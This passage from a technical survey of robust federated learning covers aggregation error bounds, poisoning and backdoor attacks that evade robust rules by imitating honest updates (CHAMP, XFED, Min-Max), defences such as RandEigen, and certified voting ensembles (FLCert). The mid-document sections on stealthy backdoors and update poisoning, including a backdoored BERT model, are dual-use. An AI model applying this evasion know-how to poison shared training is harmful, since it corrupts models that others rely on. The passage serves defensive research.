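Closeness in each round carries over to the whole of training. If honest clients compute exact gradients on all their data and the server takes $T$ steps with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, it ends up with a model $\hat\theta$ for which

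$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}$ is the honest clients' average loss, $G^2$ is the largest spread of their gradients at any model, and $C$ depends on the starting model and the shape of the loss. A gradient of zero would mean no small step can reduce the honest loss.

### The error that honest differences leave behind

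More training shrinks the second term but not the first. Part of the spread is noise, because clients usually compute gradients on small random batches, and they can reduce it by averaging over more data. The rest comes from differences between their datasets, which averaging does not remove.

Nor can a better rule remove the resulting error. Any learning method that copes with every set of smooth losses whose gradient spread is at most $G^2$ must tolerate a squared gradient of at least the order of

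$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 .$$

Two different situations can look identical to the server. Suppose three hospitals out of ten send updates that train the model to treat a certain shadow on a scan as a sign of disease. They may be honest hospitals that see a rare condition, while three of the others are malicious, or they may be the malicious ones themselves. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it produces the same model, which must be wrong in at least one of them. Letting several models vote does not help, since the votes would also be the same. Trusted reference data could help the server determine which hospitals are right.

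Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, sharpen this argument. They first point out that a fixed limit $G$ on the honest spread is unrealistic even for fitting a straight line. In their example, the model has one parameter $\theta$, one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is 0, so their disagreement grows without limit as $\theta$ grows. They therefore allow the spread to be as large as

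$$G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\|^2 ,$$

where $B$ measures how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from its best parameters. An algorithm can then guarantee an honest loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises around its minimum.

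An honest majority is therefore not always enough. When $B = 0$, the limit on the fraction of malicious clients is one half. The two-client example has $B^2 = 1$, which lowers the limit to one third. The error also grows quickly near the limit. With 30% of clients malicious, the factor in front of $G^2/8\mu$ is 0.75 for $B^2 = 0$ and 3 for $B^2 = 1$. These are worst cases, and training can go well even close to the limit. In one of the experiments, a robust method fitted a usable regression model with three malicious clients and seven honest clients that held a single data point each.

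That method used nearest-neighbour mixing, a repair from *Fixing by Mixing*. Before applying the robust rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including itself. This lowers any rule's $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$, which has the best possible order as long as the original $\kappa$ stays bounded. In the earlier example with ten numbers, nine honest clients average 1.0 and the tenth sends −59. After mixing, each honest client's value is 1.0, so the median is 1.0 instead of 0.95.

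The repair also can't distinguish a rare case from an attack. If the tenth client is the honest hospital with the rare disease and sends 6, the median after mixing is again 1.0, which is further from the honest average of 1.5 than the plain median of 1.05.

Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data (α = 0.1). The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without malicious clients, accuracy was 98.0%.

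| Rule | Rule alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Mixing helps a lot, but the attacks still lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more. These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so a server that must decide when to stop training could do worse. The trimmed mean performs badly on its own even though its $\kappa$ has the best possible order, so $\kappa$ is a poor predictor of how a rule performs in practice. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain the gap.

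How robust a rule appears also depends on the attack used to test it. The geometric median alone reached 92.0% under one attack and 57.9% under another, so testing only the first would have made it look nearly safe. Allouah and colleagues therefore argue for judging a rule by its worst result across attacks.

### Small errors in many parameters

The definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness does not mention the number of parameters, $d$, but the spread on its right side adds up the variation in all of them. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, use a stricter yardstick, the honest vectors' largest variance along any single direction, $\|\Sigma_S\|_2$. They ask for the smallest $\beta$ that guarantees

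$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\| \le \beta\sqrt{\|\Sigma_S\|_2} .$$

For the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, $\beta$ can grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Lee and colleagues say modern networks have more than $2^{30}$ parameters, which makes $\sqrt d$ about 33,000.

The error grows with the number of parameters because many small errors add up. Suppose a very large number of clients take part, and the honest values for each parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, independently of the other parameters. If 10% of clients are malicious and send very low values, they shift the median of each parameter by about 0.14, which is hardly noticeable for one parameter. Over 10,000 parameters, the shifts add up to a distance of 14, in a direction along which honest clients have a standard deviation of only 1. The attackers can choose the direction by pushing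 some parameters up and others down.

The figure of 33,000 is too high for small federations. A hundred vectors can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions, so their total spread is at most 99 times their largest variance in one direction. Combined with the bound on $\kappa$, this limits the growth of $\beta$ to at most the square root of the number of clients. The dimension problem reaches its full size only when there are about as many clients as parameters. The problem is much smaller for predictions, regardless of the number of clients, because a prediction on CIFAR-10 has only ten entries, one for each class.

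### From parameters to predictions

A model can also be very close to the honest average and still behave differently. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) argue in *Stealth by Conformity* that small, well-placed changes to a deep network's parameters can have disproportionately large effects on its behaviour.

A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is high enough. If the top left pixel is black in all the honest clients' images, an attacker can change that pixel's weight without affecting the model's answers on any of them. By raising this one weight far enough, the attacker can make the model answer "cat" for any picture whose top left pixel has been turned white.

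The guarantee for training has the same gap. It limits the gradient of the loss on the honest clients' data, which contain no images with the attacker's trigger, so a backdoor can leave this loss nearly unchanged.

In one of McGaughey and colleagues' experiments, ten clients trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and one of them planted a backdoor without trying to hide it. The backdoor worked on 99.2% of the images with the trigger under plain averaging and on 99.8% under the geometric median, although one malicious client in ten is far below the rule's limit of half.

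### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Krum and similar rules discard outliers, so an attacker can try to evade them by submitting harmful updates that aren't outliers. Two studies set the pattern for these attacks. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored their attacks to particular rules and, in the strongest version, let the attacker see all clients' data and code. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, also designed attacks for an attacker who sees only the clients it controls and doesn't know the server's rule. In both studies, the malicious clients, typically about 20% of all clients, pool what they know about honest updates and submit nearly identical harmful ones.

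*XFED* disproves the assumption that attackers must communicate or see other clients' updates to stay inconspicuous. In its attack, each compromised device acts alone, using only its own data and the successive shared models to estimate how far an update can deviate without looking unusual.

The paper also reruns the older attacks. The table shows by how many percentage points three attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and IID data. Accuracy without an attack was between 80% and 87%. Min-Max is one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks, and FLAME is a defence designed against backdoors.

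| Defence | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72.2 | 22.1 | 76.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.6 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.4 | 16.0 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.6 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | not tested | 28.4 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | not tested | 7.7 | 8.8 |

Attackers who act alone do about as much damage to robust averaging as those who coordinate. Against the median, the attack by Fang and colleagues still does more damage, as does an attack with fake clients, which lowers the median's performance by 38.2 points. On MNIST, XFED defeated FLAME and four other defences with only 5% of clients malicious. FLTrust, which relies on trusted data, was the most robust defence overall. For servers without such data, *XFED* recommends Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors that Krum ranks highest, as long as fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

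McGaughey and colleagues' results make that recommendation look risky where backdoors are a concern. Their attack, CHAMP, also needs no knowledge of the server's rule or of other clients' updates. The malicious client checks each new shared model for signs that its earlier contributions got through, and if they did not, it imitates ordinary updates more closely. This breaks the assumption that harmful updates look different from honest ones. The table compares CHAMP with an ordinary backdoor attack by the share of images with the trigger that the final model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

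| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.2% | not tested | 50.6% | not tested |
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0.0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Geometric median | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |

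McGaughey and colleagues report that CHAMP raises attack success by an average of 47.07% across nine defences and both datasets, and the individual results show that this figure is in percentage points. Rules that select some updates and discard the others, such as Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan (which adds a trimming step to Krum's selection), stop the ordinary attack but fail almost completely against CHAMP. For four of the nine defences, however, CHAMP does no better than the ordinary attack on Fashion-MNIST, in two cases because the ordinary attack already succeeds almost every time.

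Selection can leave a model more vulnerable to a backdoor than plain averaging does. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked every time against Krum but only about half the time against averaging. Krum keeps a single client's update, so an attacker who gets selected determines the whole result for that round, whereas averaging dilutes the attacker's update with nine honest ones. The model's ordinary accuracy under Krum barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.7%.

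The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. One client in ten was malicious and took part in every round. McGaughey and colleagues also tried three measures of similarity to honest updates and reported the one that worked best against each defence, a choice that an attacker who doesn't know the defence could not make. On CIFAR-10, using one measure throughout lowers the average rise from about 43 points to 38, so this choice explains little of the effect. However, the data were IID, which should make hiding harder, because an unusual update stands out less when honest clients have different data.

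### How many clients an attacker can control

In the main experiments of these attack studies, 10% to 20% of the clients are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider such shares unrealistic for the systems that companies run. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so the compromised share of up to 25% assumed in leading attacks would mean up to 250 million phones.

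They also argue that only two kinds of attacker matter in practice. The first knows nothing about the model and can only tamper with data before training. The second sees the model on compromised devices and alters the updates during training, which is harder to do on many devices. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging for realistic shares of each kind of attacker, when there are many clients and only some take part in each round. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

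| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Update poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

At these shares, most rounds include no attacker. If the server samples 1,000 phones per round and 0.01% of phones are malicious, it picks a malicious one about once every ten rounds. The claim in earlier work that plain averaging fails with a single malicious client is true if that client takes part in the round and may send anything, as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues. But training usually recovers between attacks.

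With 1% of clients malicious, models trained with robust aggregation rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. Norm bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit and then takes a plain average, protected as well as the sophisticated rules. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was effective against data poisoning.

Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, split unevenly among 1,000 clients, the plain average, trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Using Krum would have reduced this server's accuracy far more than any attack in the table.

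In small federations of banks or hospitals, with up to about a hundred members, Shejwalkar and colleagues by contrast found data poisoning completely ineffective even against plain averaging. They consider update poisoning unlikely in these federations because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

The study's figures support the simple defences better than plain averaging. Compromising 0.01% of phones, which would be 100,000 out of a billion, lowered plain averaging's accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. The study covers only untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show that norm bounding stops backdoors.

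*XFED* disagrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues, whom it interprets as saying that plain averaging is enough. It argues that malware could spread through malicious apps or faulty updates and then act on each phone without instructions, which the Android malware Joker and Triada have shown is feasible. An attacker could also register fake clients, which cost much less than hacked phones, though a server that verifies its clients may detect them.

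This answers the objection that coordinating so many devices is impractical, but not the objection about their number. XFED's main results assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which would be 200,000 devices in a system with a million. A simulation with 50,000 clients, of which 1% took part in each round, also assumed 20%. XFED is reported to defeat several defences with as few as 5% of clients malicious, but that is still 50 times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, and the dispute is mostly about how many devices an attacker could realistically infect.

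The need to control many clients is a weaker defence in small federations. One compromised hospital in a group of ten makes up 10% of the clients, the share that CHAMP needed. *XFED* and Shejwalkar and colleagues agree that breaking into several well-protected organisations is hard, but CHAMP needs only one here, and a dishonest employee might be enough. Contracts and audits then matter more than the aggregation rule.

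### Filtering along the direction of greatest spread

Lee and colleagues address the dimension problem with a rule called RandEigen. It relies on the fact that a minority can drag the average far away only by pulling together in some direction, which adds variance along that direction. The server therefore filters the updates step by step:

1. It finds the direction in which the received updates vary most.
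2. It measures how far each update is from the average along this direction and removes updates at random, with a probability proportional to that distance. The farthest update always goes.
3. It repeats this until the largest variance stops changing, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or removals.
4. It averages the updates that remain.

Earlier filters of this kind also had a $\beta$ that does not grow with $d$, but their running time grew at least as fast as $d^2$, which is too slow for a large network. Researchers therefore split the parameters into blocks of 1,000 and filtered each block separately, but this lost the guarantee. The filters also needed a threshold based on the variance of clean updates, which is rarely available to the server. RandEigen first compresses the updates with a random projection that roughly preserves distances, so its running time grows only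 slightly faster than the size of the input. It also needs no threshold, though the server must still supply an estimate of the malicious share.

The main tests used 100 clients for image tasks and 20 for fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. The most demanding attack was HiDRA, which targets the earlier filters. The table shows accuracy when 20% of clients are malicious.

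| Task | Plain average, no attack | RandEigen under HiDRA | Earlier filters under HiDRA | Plain average under HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% and 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 76.8% | 10.1% and 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment (BERT) | 94.5% | 92.7% | 43.7% and 47.1% | 44.8% |

RandEigen also lowered the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100% to 6.6%. It aggregated one round of image updates in about 2.5 seconds, while the earlier filters took more than 30. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most about two points. The defence worked when up to a third of clients were malicious. Beyond that, either accuracy collapsed or the attack succeeded as often as it did without a defence.

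The earlier filters had coped well with attacks that were not designed for them, so a defence's record against standard attacks is little evidence of how it would perform against a tailored one. According to Lee and colleagues, HiDRA exploits a fixed threshold, which RandEigen does not have. RandEigen's success against HiDRA therefore doesn't show how it would perform against an attack designed to exploit its stopping rule.

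The proof offers limited reassurance. It covers malicious shares of up to one in twelve, well below the 20% in the tests, and gives

$$\beta = \sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+2\right)$$

on average over the rule's random choices, where $\epsilon$ is the malicious share. At one in twelve, $\beta$ is about 116. It rises to about 900 at a share of 1%, which must reflect the method of proof, since fewer attackers should do less harm. For the median with 100 clients, the cap from the number of clients puts $\beta$ at the order of ten. For federations of the size tested, then, the case for RandEigen rests on the experiments.

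Lee and colleagues also state that limiting the error in each round is not a complete defence, because an attack might shift every update only slightly and still succeed over many rounds. CHAMP is designed to keep its updates inconspicuous in this way, but Lee and colleagues did not test it.

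## Voting among models trained on random subsets of clients

The voting scheme of Cao and colleagues certifies individual predictions instead of limiting the error in the model's parameters. It trains each voting model by ordinary federated learning on a small random group of clients. A malicious client can corrupt only the models of the groups it belongs to, so the number of those groups limits how many votes it can change.

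The method adapts bagging (bootstrap aggregating), which trains models on random samples of one dataset and combines their predictions by vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging protects against poisoned training examples, because most small samples contain few or none of them. With 1,000 models trained on 100 examples each, the ensemble provably classifies at least 91.1% of the MNIST test digits correctly even if an attacker changes, deletes or inserts 100 training examples.

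That guarantee offers little protection in federated learning, where a malicious client can poison all its data. If 1,000 clients split MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, any two of them hold 120 images, more than the 100 in that result. Cao and colleagues therefore sample clients instead of examples, so it doesn't matter how much of its data a malicious client alters, or whether it trains at all before sending an update.

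### Counting the groups an attacker can reach

Suppose five clients form all ten possible pairs, and each pair trains one model. Each client belongs to four pairs. If all ten models would label an image "cat" without an attack, one malicious client can change at most four votes, and "cat" still wins by 6 to 4. Two malicious clients can change the votes of seven models and make "dog" win by 7 to 3.

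In general, $n$ clients form $\binom{n}{k}$ groups of size $k$. If $m$ clients are malicious, $\binom{n-m}{k}$ groups contain none of them. The attackers therefore reach a share

$$t = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

of all groups. Let $p_y$ be the share of group models that vote for the winning label $y$ when no client is malicious, and $p_z$ the share that vote for the runner-up $z$. In the worst case, every group the attackers reach would have voted for $y$ and now votes for $z$. The winner's share falls by $t$ and the runner-up's rises by $t$, so the vote margin shrinks by $2t$. The label is safe if the margin was larger than that:

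$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The largest $m$ that satisfies this inequality is the certified security level of the input. It varies across inputs because a clear digit, on which nearly all models agree, can lose more votes than an ambiguous one before the predicted label changes.

The argument assumes nothing about the attack. Its only assumption about training is that a group without malicious clients votes as it would have without the attack. Ordinary training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters, so training twice on the same clients could produce different models. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the method, fixes the seed of the random-number generator so that each group's model depends only on its clients.

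### A thousand clients in groups of ten

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, about 82% of the groups are clean. Each of the other 18% contains at least one malicious client, so the winner's margin over the runner-up must exceed about 37 percentage points. If the runner-up gets all the other votes, the winner needs over 68%.

The winning label needs fewer votes to be certified when the remaining votes are scattered over many labels. Suppose one digit gets 65% of the votes and the other nine share the rest equally. The margin is 61 points, enough to certify the label against 35 malicious clients. A server that has only the winner's share must allow for a runner-up with 35%, and can certify the label against only 16.

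Even a unanimous vote has a limit. With $p_y = 1$ and $p_z = 0$, the inequality requires more than half of all groups to be clean. A group of $k$ clients is clean with a probability of roughly $(1 - m/n)^k$, so the malicious share must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{n} < 1 - 2^{-1/k},$$

which is 6.7% for groups of ten. The exact count for 1,000 clients is 66.

The next table applies the inequality to other group sizes, again with 1,000 clients that hold equal shares of 60,000 images. The third column assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

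| Clients per group | Images behind each model | Votes the winner needs against 20 malicious clients | Most malicious clients a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52.0% | 499 |
| 2 | 120 | 54.0% | 292 |
| 5 | 300 | 59.6% | 129 |
| 10 | 600 | 68.4% | 66 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 83.5% | 33 |
| 50 | 3,000 | impossible | 13 |

With smaller groups, the ensemble can withstand more attackers, but each model learns from less data, so the models are more likely to disagree or be wrong. If each client trained alone, the ensemble could in principle withstand attacks from almost half the clients, the same limit as the median. But a digit classifier trained on one client's 60 images would be poor, and the models would rarely all agree.

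In a small federation, the server can train a model on every possible group of clients. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs. If all 45 models agree on a prediction, two malicious hospitals cannot change the majority vote, because 28 of the pairs include neither of them. With three malicious hospitals, only 21 pairs are clean, which is less than half. Each hospital would have to help train nine models, one with each of the other hospitals.

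### Why the bound cannot be improved in general

Cao and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. No method can certify a larger number of malicious clients using only the bounds on the vote shares, without assumptions about how the groups train. For any larger number, some training algorithm produces votes within those bounds and lets the attackers change the winner or force a tie.

The example with five clients shows how the proof works. Suppose nine group models vote "cat" and one votes "dog", a margin of 0.8. One malicious client belongs to 40% of the groups, so the inequality requires a margin above 0.8 and the certificate just fails. If the attacker is not in the group that voted "dog", all four of the attacker's groups voted "cat", and switching them to "dog" produces a 5–5 tie. The general proof constructs an artificial training algorithm that distributes the votes in this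 way.

Real algorithms may well do better than the certificate guarantees. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, about 92% of the ten-client groups that contain any attacker contain only one. A group that trains with the median instead of plain averaging might withstand that one attacker, but the certificate still counts the group as compromised. *FLCert* acknowledges that ignoring such knowledge about the task and the training algorithm is a limitation of its bounds.

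The aggregation rule used within the groups can still affect the certificate by changing how accurate the clean models are. In a test on MNIST with 200 groups, certified accuracy was similar for plain averaging, the trimmed mean and the median, and lower for Krum, which keeps only one client's update per round. FLTrust did best when few clients were malicious, because its 100 trusted examples help small groups train better models.

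### Estimating the vote from 500 models

A thousand clients form about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten, so the server can train only a tiny fraction of the possible models. Cao and colleagues treat these models as a random sample, much as a pollster would:

1. The server draws $N$ groups at random and trains one model on each.
2. For each test input, it counts the votes and takes the label with the most as the prediction.
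3. It computes a lower bound $\underline{p_y}$ on that label's share among all possible group models, using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a sample.
4. It takes $1 - \underline{p_y}$ as the upper bound on the runner-up's share.
5. If the lower bound is no larger than the upper bound, the server abstains, meaning that it gives neither a label nor a certificate. Otherwise it puts the two bounds into the inequality and searches for the largest $m$ that satisfies it.

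(Vote shares are multiples of $1/\binom{n}{k}$, and the server can round both bounds accordingly. This matters only when there are few possible groups.)

Any such bound can be wrong by chance. Cao and colleagues allow a total error probability α of 0.001 (this α is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter and the source weights of the same name). They divide it equally among the $d$ test inputs so that they can use the same $N$ models for all of them. With 10,000 test digits, each bound has at most a one in ten million chance of being wrong. The probability that any certificate in the test set is wrong is then at most one in 1,000.

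This caution has a price. If all $N$ sampled models agree, the lower bound is

$$\underline{p_y} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{d}\right)^{1/N},$$

which is 0.968 for 500 models. The runner-up might therefore have a share of up to 0.032, and the inequality now requires 53.2% of the groups to be clean instead of 50%. With 60 malicious clients, 53.7% are clean. With 61, only 53.1% are. The ceiling thus falls from 66 to 60, in agreement with the experiment, where certified accuracy reached zero at 61.

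The table shows how many of the 500 votes the winner needs at different certified security levels.

| Malicious clients | Clean groups | Share of all possible models the winner needs | Votes needed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0% | 309 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.6% | 355 |
| 20 | 81.6% | 68.4% | 395 |
| 40 | 66.4% | 83.6% | 459 |
| 60 | 53.7% | 96.3% | 500 |

The server abstains if the winning label gets 308 votes or fewer, even when that label is correct and no client is malicious. Abstentions count as errors, so, as *FLCert* notes, certified accuracy at $m = 0$ can be lower than the ensemble's ordinary accuracy.

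More models tighten the estimate, but with quickly diminishing returns. For a unanimous vote, the formula gives a ceiling of 42 malicious clients with 100 models, 60 with 500 and 63 with 1,000. With 500 models, accepting more risk by raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 lifts the ceiling only from 60 to 62.

The server cannot certify anything with too few models. For 10,000 test inputs, even a unanimous vote raises the lower bound above one half only when there are at least 24 models. This explains why the random-subset method in *FLCert* could not certify robustness to any malicious clients on CIFAR-10 with 20 models or on activity recognition with 15.

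### Digits and smartphone sensors

Cao and colleagues tested the method with FedAvg as the training algorithm in each group. They divided the MNIST digits among 1,000 simulated clients, with the classes spread moderately unevenly, and trained 500 models on groups of ten clients. They also used the Human Activity Recognition dataset, which divides more naturally into clients because it contains motion data from the smartphones of 30 people. The task is to identify which of six activities, such as walking or sitting, a person is doing. Each person was one client, and the server trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs, so there was no sampling error and no abstention due to uncertainty.

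On MNIST, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients, so the ensemble labels at least 88% of the test digits correctly whatever those clients do, apart from the small probability that a bound is wrong. For each digit counted in the 88%, at least 395 of the 500 models, each trained on about 600 images, must have voted for the correct label.

On the activity data, certified accuracy fell to zero with nine malicious clients out of 30, again because of the ceiling. With eight malicious clients, just over half of the 435 pairs are clean (231), but with nine, fewer than half are (210). The activity ensemble can withstand a much larger share of malicious clients than the digit ensemble because its groups are smaller, not because the task is easier.

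Cao and colleagues also varied the group size. Larger groups made the ensemble more accurate without attackers, but its certified accuracy fell to zero at a smaller number of malicious clients. Increasing the number of models from 100 to 500 raised certified accuracy considerably, while increasing it to 1,000 added little, which is consistent with the ceilings of 42, 60 and 63. Distributing classes more unevenly among clients lowered certified accuracy.

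Without an attack, a single FedAvg model trained on all clients was more accurate than the ensemble on both datasets. Each group model learns from only a small part of the data, and voting does not fully make up for that. On MNIST, abstentions may account for part of the difference.

The single model's certified accuracy drops to zero with one malicious client, because that client can move a plain average to any value. Cao and colleagues say it is unknown whether robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum have certified accuracy above zero when a client is malicious, so they could not include them in the comparison. The result therefore does not prove that voting beats these rules in practice.

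### What the clients pay

A client belongs to $kN/n$ groups on average. This average is five in the MNIST experiment, so a client typically helps train five models instead of one. On the activity data, each person belongs to 29 of the 435 pairs. The server has to store all the models and run every input through each of them at prediction time, though it can run them in parallel.

*FLCert* limits the clients' workload by choosing $k = n/N$, so that each client belongs to one group on average. With 1,000 clients and 500 models, each group has two clients. The random draws then leave out about 37% of the clients, so the ensemble learns from less data than it could, although the guarantee still holds. Small groups also train faster. On MNIST, a group model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single model trained on all clients.

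With the same amount of training, the random-subset method certified fewer inputs than disjoint groups when few clients were malicious, because estimating the vote shares reduces the margin, but it certified more when many were. On the activity data, raising the number of models from 15 to 500 let it certify some inputs against eight malicious clients, but each person then had to help train about 33 models. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) uses only disjoint groups, citing the training that random subsets require and the low certified accuracy they can have when there are few attackers.

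### The full vote and the sampled vote

The theorem for the random-subset method applies to the vote of all possible group models. The server predicts with only the 500 models it has trained, and their vote can differ from the full vote when the full vote is close.

Suppose the vote would be unanimous without attackers, and 60 clients chosen at random turn malicious. At least one of them is in 46.3% of all possible groups, so the correct label would still win the full vote. Among 500 sampled groups, about 231 on average contain a malicious client, but the probability that 250 or more do, enough to force at least a tie, is about 5%. This is far higher than the one in 1,000 that Cao and colleagues allow for a wrong certificate, because their figure covers only errors in estimating the vote shares.

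An attacker can reach more models by choosing which clients to compromise. Clients belong to five of the 500 groups on average, but about 3% belong to ten or more by chance. An attacker who knew the groups could reach half of the sampled models by taking over the roughly 35 clients with the most memberships. In the full vote, this choice would make no difference, because every client belongs to the same number of groups. A server that relies on a sample should therefore keep the groups as secret as it can. Each client inevitably learns how many models it helps train, but it need not learn this about other clients.

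The problem does not occur when the server trains every group, as in the activity experiment, because the sampled vote is then the full vote. It also does not occur with disjoint groups, because each client belongs to only one.

### Certified does not mean correct

A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same. If all 500 models classify a badly written 7 as a 1, the server certifies the wrong answer against 60 malicious clients. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so measuring it requires a test set whose labels are known. For a new input, the server gets a label and a certified security level, but no evidence that the label is right.

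The certificate counts clients with poor data as honest if they are not malicious. If 300 out of 1,000 clients carelessly mislabel their images, about 97% of groups of ten contain at least one of them, so they already influence the votes from which the server computes the margin. The certified security level falls if careless labelling makes the models disagree, but stays high if it makes them agree on a mistake. Treating the careless clients as malicious would not help, because 300 is far above the ceiling of 60. Weighting sources by their match with trusted data, as Konstantinov and Lampert do, addresses this problem more directly.

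The certificate also assumes a fixed input. For a backdoor, the server can compute certificates on images that carry the trigger, and *FLCert* found about the same certified accuracy on these as on ordinary images. A small trigger has little effect on clean models, so they still outvote the poisoned ones. But no certificate of this kind rules out an attacker who controls no clients and changes the vote by altering an image enough that the clean models misclassify it.

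Nakada and colleagues point out that researchers compute certified accuracy from models trained only with honest clients, while a real server may already have malicious ones. The argument also works in reverse. If at most $m$ clients are malicious and the full vote has a margin above $2t$, replacing them with honest clients could not change the winner. The server can therefore certify a prediction even with attackers among its clients, as long as it does not underestimate their number.

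The guarantee may be too pessimistic for a whole test set, because each certificate assumes the worst choice of malicious clients for that input, while a real attacker has to use the same clients against all inputs. The 20 clients whose groups all voted correctly on one digit may belong to groups that were already wrong on another. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) addresses the corresponding problem for poisoned training examples by bounding how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once. It finds that this can give a much stronger guarantee than separate certificates.

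The server cannot check how many clients are malicious, so it has to assume a limit. A ceiling of 6% is adequate if attackers control at most 1% of clients, as Shejwalkar and colleagues expect for production systems, but an attacker who can register fake clients cheaply could exceed it. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that making 5% of a federation malicious costs $17,000 if the attacker takes over 170 of its 3,400 genuine clients, but $179 if the attacker adds 179 fake ones. At about a dollar per fake client, pushing a federation of 1,000 honest clients past the 6% ceiling would cost less than $100. At that price, the guarantee offers little protection unless the server verifies its clients' identities before it draws the groups.

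## Voting among models trained on disjoint groups of clients

In FLCert-D, the second variant of *FLCert*, Cao and colleagues put every client in exactly one group, so a malicious client can corrupt only one model and the server just counts the votes. In the random-subset method, by contrast, a client usually helps train several models, and the server has to estimate how all possible groups would vote.

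### From user IDs to groups

The server applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each client's user ID into a seemingly random number between 1 and $N$. Clients with the same number form a group, and each group trains one model by ordinary federated learning. Clients cannot change their IDs after registration, so they cannot move to another group.

Levine and Feizi (2020) had already split the examples of a single dataset this way in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA). DPA requires each example's hash to depend only on the example itself, so adding, removing or altering other examples never moves it to a different part. The same property matters for clients. If the server sorted clients by ID and assigned them to groups in turn, a single new registration could shift every later client to a different group and change nearly all the models.

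However, hashing makes the groups uneven in size. If 1,000 clients are spread over 500 groups at random, about 68 groups will have no clients and about 135 will have only one. The guarantee still holds, but an empty group's model has no training data, so its vote carries no information.

### Counting the votes

Suppose that without an attack $n_y$ models vote for the winning label $y$ and $n_z$ for the runner-up $z$. In the worst case, each of $m$ malicious clients is in a different group and turns a vote for $y$ into a vote for $z$. After the attack, the votes therefore satisfy

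$$n'_y \ge n_y - m, \qquad n'_z \le n_z + m .$$

The label $y$ still wins if $n_y - m$ is larger than $n_z + m$. If the two are equal, the server picks the label that comes first in a fixed order. The certified security level is therefore

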